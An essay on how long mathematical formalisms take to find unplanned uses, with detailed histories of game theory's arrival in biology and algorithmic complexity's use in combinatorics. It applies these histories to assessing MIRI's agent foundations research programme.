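# How long formal theories take to prove useful, and how to judge agent foundations research in the meantime

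## The argument from slow successes and the terms it uses

In a 1954 address to Princeton alumni, the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, claimed that mathematics generally becomes useful only long after its discovery. He put the delay at "anything from 30 to 100 years, in some cases even more" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Lapse Quotes*, from volume 6 of his *Collected Works*). In a longer extract in WIST (2021), an online collection of quotations, he also says that nobody could have known in what area such mathematics would become useful, and that the whole system runs without any desire for usefulness.

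The remark matters to anyone who has to judge theoretical work before it has shown results. An example of such work is agent foundations, mathematical research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals. Researchers do this work in order to align advanced AI, which means making sure that systems more capable than people reliably pursue ends that are good for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published an agenda for this research in December 2014 and employed a team on it until June 2024. Critics point out that people outside the programme have made little use of its results. A defender can reply that, by von Neumann's reckoning, it is far too early to expect them to.

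Von Neumann offered a rule of thumb rather than a count, and he had already described a large exception to it. In a 1947 essay (published in Czech as *Matematik*, 1965), he wrote that Newton devised his version of the calculus essentially for mechanics and developed the two more or less together. There was no delay in that case, because Newton had the use in mind from the start. So we first need to settle what kind of usefulness is supposed to come after the delay.

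### Uses, planned and unplanned

A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions and theorems meant to capture an informal idea, such as strategy, randomness or agency. A planned use is one its authors were aiming at, as Newton aimed at mechanics. An unplanned use is in a field, or solves a problem, that they were not aiming at.

In 2011 the mathematician Peter Rowlett collected seven histories of the second sort in *Nature* as *The unplanned impact of mathematics*. He was writing against funders in Britain and the United States who wanted researchers to predict the impact of their work before doing it, and he argued that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find an application. Julia Collins contributed the history of knot theory, which began in attempts to understand the structure of atoms. People thought it useless for most of two centuries, but biologists now learn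 it to understand DNA.

Some cases are harder to classify. William Rowan Hamilton discovered the quaternions in 1843. They are four-part numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *cj* + *dk*, with *i*² = *j*² = *k*² = *ijk* = −1, and he spent the rest of his life promoting them for geometry, mechanics and optics. By the end of the century, most physicists had switched to vector calculus. According to Mark McCartney and Tony Mann in the same collection, quaternions had become indispensable in robotics and computer graphics about 150 years after their discovery, because they handle rotations in three dimensions better than matrices do. Hamilton could not have had computer graphics in mind, but rotation is part of geometry, which was one of his stated aims. Whether this use was unplanned or planned but very late depends on how narrowly one describes that aim.

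Fruitfulness is a formalism's tendency to yield results beyond those its authors built it for, and unplanned uses are the usual sign of it. A formalism may be fruitful long before anyone finds an unplanned use for it, so an early lack of such uses is hard to interpret. Lag is the time from a formalism's first statement to a named unplanned use. Anyone who quotes a lag should give both dates, because choosing different dates can change the figure by a factor of several.

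General relativity is a stock example of old mathematics put to new use, but the length of the delay depends on which mathematics is counted. Graham Hoare, also writing in Rowlett's collection, dates the main ideas of modern differential geometry to a lecture that Bernhard Riemann gave in 1854, 61 years before Einstein published the general theory in 1915. But the tool Einstein took up was the tensor calculus, which Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro began to develop in 1892, 20 years before Einstein enlisted a friend to help him use it in 1912. The first figure starts from the theory of curved spaces and the second from a method of calculating with them, so both are defensible as long as the writer specifies which formalism is meant. According to Hoare, Riemann also foresaw that his spaces could be models of the physical world, so a strict reader might not count relativity as an unplanned use. Von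 Neumann used differential geometry as an example too, together with group theory, and said that physics found a use for one after ten years and for the other after a hundred, though neither number follows from Hoare's dates.

### What agent foundations is

MIRI announced the agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda document was first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI gave it its present name in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda it was about to start.

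The agenda addresses the problem that a capable search process finds solutions its designers did not think of. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, give a small example from 2002, when a genetic algorithm meant to build an oscillator turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its testers could produce similar surprises with much worse results, even after passing their tests. They argue that builders therefore also need a formal understanding, which consists of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until such systems exist, and the agenda is about the first.

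Soares and Fallenstein take computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon solved the problem in principle by describing ideal play as a tree of possible moves and a method for working back through it. The full tree is far too large to build, so this did not yield a practical chess program, but it gave programmers the concepts they needed to explain why a shortcut ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein want similar foundations for general intelligence. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they claim that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come first.

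MIRI's name for the core of the agenda is highly reliable agent design, the search for complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision. It has four main topics:

- Logical uncertainty is the study of how to reason well about logical and mathematical facts that one has not had the time or the means to work out. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, but a person with the full plans of a complicated machine may still not know which chute the ball will come out of.
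- Decision theory asks what it means for one available action to be the best, when a deterministic program will in fact take only one of them. If such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning recommends defection, although whatever the program does its copy will do too.
- Self-trust, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how a system can rely on a successor more intelligent than itself, whose actions it cannot compute in advance. The natural inference (it reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound) leads to inconsistency in formal logic, by results going back to Gödel.
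- Embedded agency is the situation of an agent that is a part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Earlier theories put the agent outside, with a single channel for observations. The 2014 document treats the topic under the heading of realistic world-models, and MIRI's researchers adopted the newer name later.

Critics and defenders mostly argue about these four topics, though the agenda also covers systems that accept correction and systems that learn what to value.

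In 2018 MIRI restated the purpose of this research in a piece published under the name of Nate Soares, one of the agenda's two authors, who noted that several colleagues had written parts of it. Soares wrote that the aim was "deconfusion", making a topic clear enough that people can think about it without constantly talking nonsense, and that solutions to these problems would not directly show anyone how to build a safe AI. His example of deconfusion is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have said what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student of twenty now can, because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares describes logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, as another example. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of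 how to do this, even in principle. Soares was excited by the fact that they now could, rather than by any particular theorem.

### Two questions that critics and defenders merge

Whether a programme has met its own aim is a separate question from whether it has been useful elsewhere, since a formalism can do either without the other. Knot theory, for example, failed as an account of atoms but later became useful in biology.

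For agent foundations, the first of these is hard to answer because its supporters have described the aim in several ways. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the published and informal arguments into four cases. The most modest, incidental utility, is only that the research improves understanding of some topics relevant to AI safety, without ranking it above other approaches. The second is a strong form of the case for deconfusion, that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without it. The remaining two are special cases of deconfusion that require a precise theory. The precise specification case requires a theory that lets us understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how at least one advanced AI system will act, so that people could then build that system on purpose. The prediction case requires a theory that does this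 for every advanced AI system, including those that other people have built by methods nobody understands.

Whether a theory succeeds depends on which of these it is judged by. A theory that never led to a working system would fail at precise specification but could still succeed at deconfusion, since Rice and Manheim allow that even an imprecise theory, or none, may be enough if people end up much less confused.

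Nate Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory (MIRI's account of rational choice), and that "they're not supposed to". This fairly answers critics who take the absence of engineering applications as proof that the programme has missed its own target. But Soares admits that, for now, outsiders must recognise the deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations. The people best placed to say that a confusion has lifted are therefore the people who were working on it. An unplanned use would provide a check that doesn't depend on their word, so it is worth asking about even though nobody at MIRI was aiming for one.

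MIRI also thought unplanned uses could be harmful. In the same 2018 statement, it cites the historical precedent for deep insights "yielding unexpected practical applications" as a reason for secrecy, because a good theory of how to align an optimiser might also help someone build a more powerful one.

### The argument in four steps

The lag argument is the claim that a young formalism's lack of unplanned uses is weak evidence against it, because successful formalisms also took decades to acquire them. The argument applies to agent foundations as follows.

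1. Some fruitful formalisms had no unplanned use for decades.
2. Agent foundations is about twelve years old.
3. So its lack of unplanned uses is weak evidence against it.
4. So funders should not withdraw for that reason.

This argument is a reconstruction from parts that different people supplied. Von Neumann and Rowlett provide the first step, and Rowlett also advises funders about mathematics in general. Nate Soares comes closest to applying the argument to MIRI, in a passage headed "Early deconfusion work just isn't that useful (yet)". Elsewhere in the same statement, he cites the slow acceptance of complex numbers as one of his precedents.

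The first step is a weak claim, since a single well-dated case would make it true. Game theory's use in biology and algorithmic complexity's use in combinatorics are two candidates. The weakness is in the word "some", because the sample of cases leaves out failures. Rowlett collected his seven histories by asking members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for unsung stories of unplanned impact, which excludes any formalism that still had no use after 150 years. This is a selection effect, since people remember and count the formalisms that succeeded.

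Step 2 depends on when one starts counting. The agenda was announced a little under twelve years before October 2026. But the lags in the historical cases are for single formalisms, and a research programme contains many, of different ages. Logical induction, for example, dates from 2016. Soares and Fallenstein, however, trace the study of probabilities for logical sentences back at least to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964, so a critic could say that this line of work has had some seventy years to prove useful. Step 2 holds only if the new formalisms differ enough from the older ones to be dated separately.

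The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the first two do not establish. Twelve years without an unplanned use is weak evidence only if formalisms that turn out fruitful usually have none by that age, about as often as those that turn out barren. A handful of slow successes cannot establish those frequencies. The step also assumes that agent foundations resembles the formalisms in the comparison, including in how many people had the chance to use them. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, so outsiders could not find uses for those results. This helps explain a lack of unplanned uses for the later work, but not for logical induction, which was already public. Even if the third step holds, it covers only unplanned uses. A formalism may show an early sign, something observable before any unplanned use that makes one more likely, such as adoption by people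 with no stake in the programme. If agent foundations also lacked early signs, that would be separate evidence against it, which the lag argument does not address.

The argument moves from belief to action between its third and fourth steps. Philosophers of science distinguish accepting a theory, which means believing that it is good, from pursuing it, which means working on it because it may prove good. A funder can pursue a theory she does not accept. But weak evidence against a programme is not evidence for it, so the argument gives a funder who thought the programme's chances poor in 2014 no reason to think them better now. She also has to compare it with other uses of the money. The words "for that reason" leave her free to withdraw for other reasons, and MIRI's own account of its purpose suggests one. In its 2018 statement, MIRI said that its goal was to resolve enough confusion before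 AI became capable of catastrophe, and that haste was essential. In the slow successes, somebody found a use that nobody had planned, and the date did not matter to the theory's authors. Agent foundations has a planned use with a deadline, so a history of long delays offers little reassurance that it will be useful in time.

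## How long game theory took to become useful in biology

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose. Its founders meant it for the study of human behavior, particularly in economics, but biologists now routinely use it to explain how animals fight, mate and care for their young. Biologists needed several attempts to make it work, and we can date each one from the published papers. This history is therefore a good test of the first step of the lag argument, that some fruitful formalisms had no unplanned use for decades.

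### The mathematics and the attempts to use it

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players may choose at random among a finite number of options, every such game has a value such that one player can guarantee winning at least that much on average, and the other can guarantee losing no more than that on average. In 1944 von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which extended the theory to more players and to games in which gains and losses do not cancel out. In 1950 John Nash introduced what is now called the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

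Biologists had meanwhile arrived at game-theoretic reasoning independently. In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce males and females in about equal numbers. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton 1967) sets out the argument in steps. Suppose male births are less common than female births. A newborn male then has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to produce males have more grandchildren than average. Their genes spread, male births become more common, and the advantage fades as the ratio approaches one to one. The same reasoning applies if females are the rarer sex. The best sex to produce depends on what other parents are producing, which is the kind of problem game theory studies.

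Fisher reached the argument independently of von Neumann. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) reports that he was still unaware of von Neumann's 1928 theorem in 1934, when he found a randomised solution to an old card game called Le Her. In 1958 Fisher suggested that game theory might make the relations between species easier to understand, but nobody took up the suggestion.

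The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the first sustained attempt to use game theory in biology in *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961). He treated a whole population as a player playing against its environment. The payoff was the population's probability of surviving one more generation, and he recommended the maximin strategy, the one with the least bad worst case.

W. D. Hamilton, a British biologist, came closer in 1967. He studied species in which a few females lay eggs on the same host and their offspring mate there before the daughters leave. Brothers then compete for mates, so Fisher's argument for equal numbers of sons and daughters no longer holds. Hamilton noticed an "unexpectedly close similarity" between this problem and the theory of games, and described a sex ratio as a play by the individual against the population.

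Maynard Smith and Price (1973) made the attempt that lasted, in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. They asked why animals of the same species so rarely injure each other seriously when they fight. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price's explanation relied on a new concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Roughly, a strategy is an ESS if, when most of a population adopts it, no mutant with a different strategy has greater reproductive success.

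### Counting the years

The table gives the lag in years for each pairing of a piece of mathematics with a biological paper.

| Counting from | To Lewontin (1961) | To Hamilton (1967) | To Maynard Smith and Price (1973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax theorem (1928) | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book (1944) | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Nash equilibrium (1950) | 11 | 17 | 23 |

The most defensible figure is 29 years, from 1944 to 1973.

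The case for 1973 is that lasting use began then. Grodwohl and Geoff Parker, who was an early worker in the field, interviewed early workers for *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (2023). They report that Lewontin's paper generated no research programme and that Lewontin lost enthusiasm for the idea. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, a later review, finds very few papers on games and biology in the decade after Lewontin's paper. Hamilton's work succeeded, but he developed it from Fisher's argument and mentioned game theory as something it resembled. If that resemblance counts as a use, the delay was 23 years.

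Game theory quickly became useful in biology after 1973. By 1979 Maynard Smith could list eight different problems that biologists had treated with it, including the dispersal of animals and the allocation of resources in plants. It also produced predictions that fieldwork could contradict. Grodwohl and Parker describe a study of golden digger wasps, which sometimes share a burrow. Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins first supposed that founding a burrow and joining another wasp's were two strategies with equal payoffs. The researchers rejected that model because founders did about twice as well as joiners. A second model, in which a wasp cannot tell whether a burrow is already in use, fitted a population in New Hampshire but not one in Michigan. This is a modest but clear use of game theory, and Lewontin's analogy led to nothing comparable.

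The starting date is harder to settle. The minimax theorem is too early, because it applies only when one side's gain is the other's loss, and two animals that injure each other can both lose. The ESS is mathematically closest to Nash's equilibrium, which it refines. But Sigmund reports that Maynard Smith did not know the literature on Nash equilibria when he defined the ESS. He borrowed the vocabulary of strategies and payoffs, which he credited to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A reader who cares more about mathematical similarity than about what Maynard Smith borrowed could reasonably count from Nash's work in 1950 and get 23 years.

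The end date could also be set a few years earlier, which would shorten the lag to 26 or 28 years. Maynard Smith worked out the formal conditions for an ESS in 1970 and published a short essay on the subject in 1972.

### How selection took the place of reasoning

Classical game theory assumes that each player works out what a clever opponent will do and chooses accordingly. In *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, a 1997 Web of Stories interview, Maynard Smith said that an animal is "probably as thick as two planks". Someone had to replace two of the theory's basic parts before it could apply to animals.

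In economics, a payoff measures how much a player values an outcome. Maynard Smith and Price redefined it as the contribution that a contest makes to an animal's reproductive success, which for simplicity we can count in offspring. They also redefined a strategy as a rule of behaviour that an animal inherits. Rules that lead to more offspring become more common in the next generation, so, as Maynard Smith (1989) put it in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason", and nobody has to choose the strategy.

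Lewontin's attempt shows that these two changes were not enough. His players did not reason either, and their payoff, survival, was biological. But his player was a population, and its opponent was the environment, which has no interests and does not respond to what the population does. In the successful version, individuals play against other members of their own population, so the value of a strategy depends on how common it is. Grodwohl and Parker identify the change in scale from populations to individuals as the main difference between the two attempts.

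The Hawk-Dove game shows how this works. Suppose two animals compete for a prize worth 2 additional offspring, and a serious injury means 10 fewer offspring. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes threatening displays but retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so the average payoff is ½ × 2 − ½ × 10 = −4. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time and neither is injured, so the average payoff is 1. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the whole prize and the Dove gets nothing.

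| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −4 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the share of Hawks in the population. The average payoff to a Hawk is −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 6*p*, and the average payoff to a Dove is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* = 0.2. If a tenth of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk averages 1.4 and a Dove 0.9, so the share of Hawks increases. If half are Hawks, a Hawk averages −1 and a Dove 0.5, so the share of Hawks declines. Selection therefore pushes the share toward one fifth from either side, without any animal having to calculate payoffs.

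The formal definition gives the same answer. A strategy *I* is an ESS if, for every alternative *J*, either *E*(*I*, *I*) is greater than *E*(*J*, *I*), or the two are equal and *E*(*I*, *J*) is greater than *E*(*J*, *J*), where *E*(*I*, *J*) is the payoff to *I* against *J*. The second condition covers mutants that do as well as everyone else while they are rare, and requires that they do worse than *I* when playing against other mutants. Here *I* is the mixed strategy of playing Hawk one fifth of the time, and *J* plays Hawk with some other probability *q*. Every strategy earns 0.8 against *I*, so the first comparison is a tie. In the second, *E*(*I*, *J*) − *E*(*J*, *J*) = 5(*q* − 0.2)², which is positive for every *q* other than 0.2, so no alternative can invade.

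The result also shows why it mattered to treat individuals as the players. In a population of only Doves, each animal would average a payoff of 1, more than the 0.8 it gets in the stable mixture. But a single Hawk among Doves gets 2, so its descendants spread until Hawks no longer do better than Doves. Someone who assumed that evolution produces whatever is best for the population would wrongly predict that only Doves remain.

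The 1973 paper used a more complicated model. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies, among them a "Hawk" that always escalates, a "Mouse" that never does and a "Retaliator" that escalates only in response to escalation. They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff was −19.5 and a Mouse's was +19.5, so Hawk was not stable. Retaliator was stable, because no other strategy did better in a population of Retaliators. The result held under moderate changes to the numbers, but raising the chance of serious injury per dangerous move from 0.10 to 0.90 made Hawk stable.

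### What filled the delay

The 29-year delay may have occurred because the mathematics was not ready, because biologists had no question that called for it, or because too few people knew both fields.

Difficult mathematics explains little of the delay, since the Hawk-Dove calculation needs only school algebra. Maynard Smith recalled reading no more than the first chapter of a textbook by Luce and Raiffa, "just to get the notation". In *My first encounters with game theory, courtesy of George Price*, from the same Web of Stories series, he added that the problem was "almost trivial" once he thought about it in the right terms. He had to learn programming for the five-strategy model, which he could not solve on paper, but the central idea did not depend on a computer.

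Nash had described something close to the biological version in his thesis, which Sigmund dates to 1949. In the passage Sigmund quotes, large numbers of participants reach an equilibrium by accumulating experience, without full knowledge of the game or any complex reasoning. The passage remained unpublished for decades. It might have helped a biologist who read it, but Maynard Smith did his work without it.

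Biologists began using game theory before mathematicians had worked out the harder mathematics. As Grodwohl and Parker recount, nobody in 1973 knew whether every game has an ESS, how many it could have or how to find them all. John Haigh, a colleague of Maynard Smith's at the University of Sussex, showed that a game with more than two strategies may have no ESS. Mathematicians who had heard Maynard Smith lecture then spent years on such problems.

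The lack of a question for game theory to answer explains much more of the delay. Until the 1960s most biologists who thought about restrained fighting believed they already understood it. Julian Huxley, for example, argued that unrestrained fighting would injure so many animals that it would threaten the survival of the species. In 1966 George Williams published an influential attack on the habit of explaining traits by their benefit to the group. As more biologists came to think in terms of individual advantage, restraint became a puzzle, because an animal that could win by using its fangs ought to use them. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a London Review of Books review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book on the subject, describes the same change, in which animal contests went from illustrating a principle to being a paradox. By 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers was writing to Parker that someone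 would have to work out formal rules for selection acting on several individuals at once.

Biologists did have one open question about individual advantage long before 1966, the sex ratio, and game theory would have suited it well. But Fisher had already answered the basic version without game theory, so the question gave them little reason to look for new mathematics. *Game theory in biology*, a review marking fifty years since the 1973 paper, traces Fisher's line of thought back to Darwin and Carl Düsing in the nineteenth century.

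The delay is also hard to blame on a lack of people who knew both fields. Fisher had solved a card game and founded much of population genetics, and Lewontin knew game theory well enough to publish an outline of it for biologists, but both men applied it at the wrong level. Maynard Smith had known Hamilton's work since examining his doctoral thesis in 1963, but did not take up game theory for another seven years.

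Individuals did affect the last few years, though, George Price most of all. According to The Nation's *The Group*, Price was an American chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and at IBM and had no training in evolutionary biology. He sent *Nature* a manuscript, "Antlers, intraspecific combat and altruism", which argued that animals hold back in fights because an opponent might retaliate. Sigmund dates the submission to 1970, but Maynard Smith remembered refereeing it about a year before his stay in Chicago, which would make it 1969. Maynard Smith liked the paper, but it was about fifty pages long, so he recommended that Price shorten it or send it elsewhere. Price did neither, and when Maynard Smith was writing up his own work, he searched the indexes of *Nature*, found that the paper had never appeared and had to track Price down in London.

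Maynard Smith gave different accounts of who deserved the credit. In *On Evolution* (1972), he wrote that if there was anything in the idea, "the credit should go to Dr Price and not to me". In 1997, in *Publishing a paper with George Price*, another of the Web of Stories interviews, he said that he had introduced game theory and defined the ESS himself, and that Price's argument was entirely verbal. He also said that he would have just cited Price if the manuscript had been published. But Grodwohl and Parker report that Price put the manuscript aside partly because he had trouble with computer simulations, which he was using to look for strategies that resist small disturbances. That is close to the idea of an ESS, so the 1997 account probably gives Price too little credit. *Birth of the first ESS*, a study of the rediscovered manuscript, also looks for the origin of the concept in Price's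 earlier paper.

The joint paper took about three years because Price was a perfectionist who kept asking for more mathematics. Grodwohl and Parker doubt that the method would have spread as it did if it had depended on Price alone, but they think other biologists would "almost certainly" have developed something similar without Maynard Smith. If they are right, the two men explain why the method appeared in 1973 rather than a few years earlier or later, and the change in biologists' thinking during the 1960s explains most of the rest of the delay. More theorems in the 1950s would probably not have shortened it much.

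Biologists borrowed the notions of strategy and payoff, but at first they made almost no use of the theorems that game theorists had proved since 1944. The case shows that game theory found a real use that nobody had planned, but it is limited evidence that much of the existing theory was useful.

### Game theory ten to twelve years after the book

In the mid-1950s, game theory was about as old as agent foundations is now. No one had applied it successfully in biology, but many people were using it in other fields.

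Economists were the intended audience of the 1944 book on game theory, but they were the slowest to respond. Sigmund calls the book a huge success, while Grodwohl and Parker, relying on historians of the period, describe economists' interest as lukewarm. Both can be true, because the first people to use game theory extensively were applied mathematicians in military research, which the Cold War had made urgent and well funded. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, an institute that advised the US armed forces from 1948, and they valued the theory as a set of methods for making decisions under uncertainty. From the mid-1950s, social and political scientists also used it to study conflicts and how to resolve them.

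The theory had grown by then. Nash had proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The early papers collected in *The Foundations of Game Theory* show the range of the work. Morgenstern wrote on oligopoly in 1948, and G. T. Guilbaud on the theory of value in 1951. In 1953 von Neumann connected a two-person game with the assignment problem, the problem of matching people to jobs for the best total result, and in 1954 he published a numerical method for finding optimal strategies.

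Critics at the time complained mainly that the theory had not lived up to its promise. The collection includes a 1953 paper by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, "What Has Happened to the Theory of Games". In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published *Games and Decisions*, the textbook that Maynard Smith later read parts of. They wrote in its opening chapter that many social scientists had become disillusioned after an early enthusiasm, when people thought game theory had solved countless problems in economics and sociology or would do so within a few years. These complaints were about the theory's intended use in the social sciences. As late as 1982, Maynard Smith remarked in a preface that game theory had proved easier to apply to biology than to economic behaviour (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*).

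Whether this case supports the first step of the lag argument therefore depends on how one describes the founders' aim. If they were aiming only at economics, military research was an unplanned use, and it arrived within a few years of the book. Game theory would then not have gone decades without an unplanned use, and the 29-year lag would be the delay before one particular unplanned use, in biology. A broader aim is more plausible. Sigmund notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern first thought of calling the book *Theory of Rational Behaviour*, and Maynard Smith described their subject as human conflicts in general. If their aim was that broad, it covered military planning and political science, biology was the first major use outside it, and the case supports the first step.

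On either reading, people with no stake in the theory's reputation had started using it within about a decade. The lag argument leaves out this kind of early sign. An official deciding in 1956 whether to keep funding game theory would not have needed to guess that it might one day explain fights between animals, because military researchers were already using it.

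## How long algorithmic complexity took to become useful in combinatorics

The algorithmic complexity of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it by repetition. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints them can be much shorter than the list itself. Three people arrived at this definition independently in the 1960s. Decades later, other mathematicians used it to prove theorems in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks and tournaments.

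### The definition and what its inventors wanted it for

Let *U* be a programming language that turns a program *p*, written in zeros and ones, into an output *U*(*p*). The complexity of a string *x* in that language is

*C*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* },

where |*p*| is the length of the program in bits. The number depends on the language, but some languages are optimal, which means that their programs are never longer than those of any given rival by more than a fixed number of bits. An optimal language can achieve this by accepting a translator for the rival language followed by a program in that language, so the fixed number is the length of the translator. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Andrei Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly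 matters for the text of *War and Peace*.

A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. Incompressible strings exist at every length, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs. The same count shows that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The later proofs use little more than this definition and the counting argument.

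*Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 1990) traces the definition of algorithmic complexity to three people with different aims. Ray Solomonoff, a former student of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, wanted a completely general theory of how to infer what comes next from past data. He outlined the idea in a technical report in 1960 and proved in 1964 that optimal languages exist. Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its axioms in 1933, published the definition in 1965 to measure the information in a single object and to say what makes an object random. Gregory Chaitin, an 18-year-old undergraduate in New York, was studying how long a program must be to produce a given sequence, and hoped to define patternless sequences. His first paper appeared in 1966, but he didn't state the general definition until 1969.

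### Dating the uses

Computer scientists were the first to use the theory outside its own field, to prove that certain tasks cannot be done quickly. Li and Vitányi credit Wolfgang Paul's 1979 paper with the first such result. It shows that a simple computer with a single tape needs a number of steps proportional to *n*² to recognise whether a string of length *n* is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same forwards and backwards. Hennie had already proved this by counting.

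Paul's proof shows how program length can set a lower limit on running time. The machine's input is an incompressible string *w* of *n* bits, then *n* zeros, then *w* reversed. To compare the two ends, the machine must move its reading head back and forth across the zeros, carrying only its internal state. Suppose that at some point among the zeros, the list of its states at each crossing takes up only *n*/10 bits. Then anyone with that list could recover *w* by trying every possible left-hand string and keeping the one that produces the same crossings. The list would give a short description of *w*, which is impossible because *w* is incompressible. So the head must cross each of the *n* points a number of times proportional to *n*, which takes on the order of *n*² steps.

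Paul, Joel Seiferas and Janos Simon presented a more influential paper in 1980 and published it in a journal in 1981. It also simplified the proof of a known theorem about how quickly one machine can imitate another that has one more tape. New results followed in 1982, when Paul improved the bound on such imitation, and around 1984, when Wolfgang Maass, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi independently showed that a one-tape machine may need about *n*² steps to do what a two-tape machine does in *n*.

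The earliest clear case of algorithmic complexity proving useful in combinatorics is the tournament proof in Li and Vitányi's 1990 chapter. They published preliminary versions of parts of the chapter in 1988, so the date could be two years earlier. *Kolmogorov complexity arguments in combinatorics* (Li and Vitányi, 1994) gave a fuller treatment in a mathematics journal.

A later case concerns the Lovász local lemma, which guarantees that some outcome avoids a set of bad events if each is unlikely and depends on only a few of the others. Schweitzer (2008), in *Using the Incompressibility Method to obtain Local Lemma results for Ramsey-type Problems*, derived results typical of the lemma from incompressible strings. In 2009 Robin Moser gave an algorithm that finds such an outcome in many cases where the lemma had only shown that one exists. It starts from a random choice and keeps re-randomising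 the parts that still produce bad events. Mathematicians have recast his argument that the algorithm stops as an argument about compression. If it ran for too long, a record of what it re-randomised would describe the random bits it had used in fewer bits than there were.

| Years counted from | Paul's palindrome proof (1979) | New bound for one tape against two (1984) | Tournament proof (1990) | Moser's algorithm (2009) |
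|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's report (1960) | 19 | 24 | 30 | 49 |
| Solomonoff's theorem (1964) | 15 | 20 | 26 | 45 |
| Kolmogorov's paper (1965) | 14 | 19 | 25 | 44 |
| Chaitin's first paper (1966) | 13 | 18 | 24 | 43 |

The best starting date is 1964, the year of the proof that optimal languages exist. Before then, the complexity of a string depended mostly on the language chosen. Counting from 1964, the theory took 15 years to become useful for studying limits on computation and 26 years to become useful in combinatorics. If only new theorems count, and not new proofs of old ones, the first figure rises to between 18 and 20 years.

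Li and Vitányi call Janis Barzdin a pioneer of such proofs for a 1968 paper. That paper is better described as part of the theory than as an outside use, because Barzdin was studying the length of programs, which is the quantity the theory defines. Counting it as an outside use could make the first lag much shorter, since it came only four years after Solomonoff's theorem.

The later uses look unplanned. Li and Vitányi (1989) wrote in *A new approach to formal language theory by Kolmogorov complexity* that none of the inventors of algorithmic complexity originally had proofs about running time in mind. It is less clear whether the use in combinatorics was unplanned, because Kolmogorov was interested in that field. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, the English version of his 1965 paper), he set his new algorithmic approach beside a combinatorial one,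 which measures information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities. He later argued that information theory needed finite, combinatorial foundations. But he wanted combinatorics to support a theory of information. Li and Vitányi did the reverse, using the theory to prove theorems in combinatorics, so their use was unplanned unless one describes his aim very loosely.

### The tournament proof

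In a tournament, every player plays every other player once and there are no draws. A group of players is transitive if someone can rank them so that each player beat everyone ranked lower. Three players A, B and C are not transitive if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The question is how large a transitive group every tournament of a given size must contain.

Li and Vitányi prove that the answer for *n* players is at most 1 + 2⌈log *n*⌉, where the logarithm is base 2 and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 players, this bound is 21. Finding one tournament of that size with no transitive group of 22 is enough to prove it, since any larger transitive group contains one of 22.

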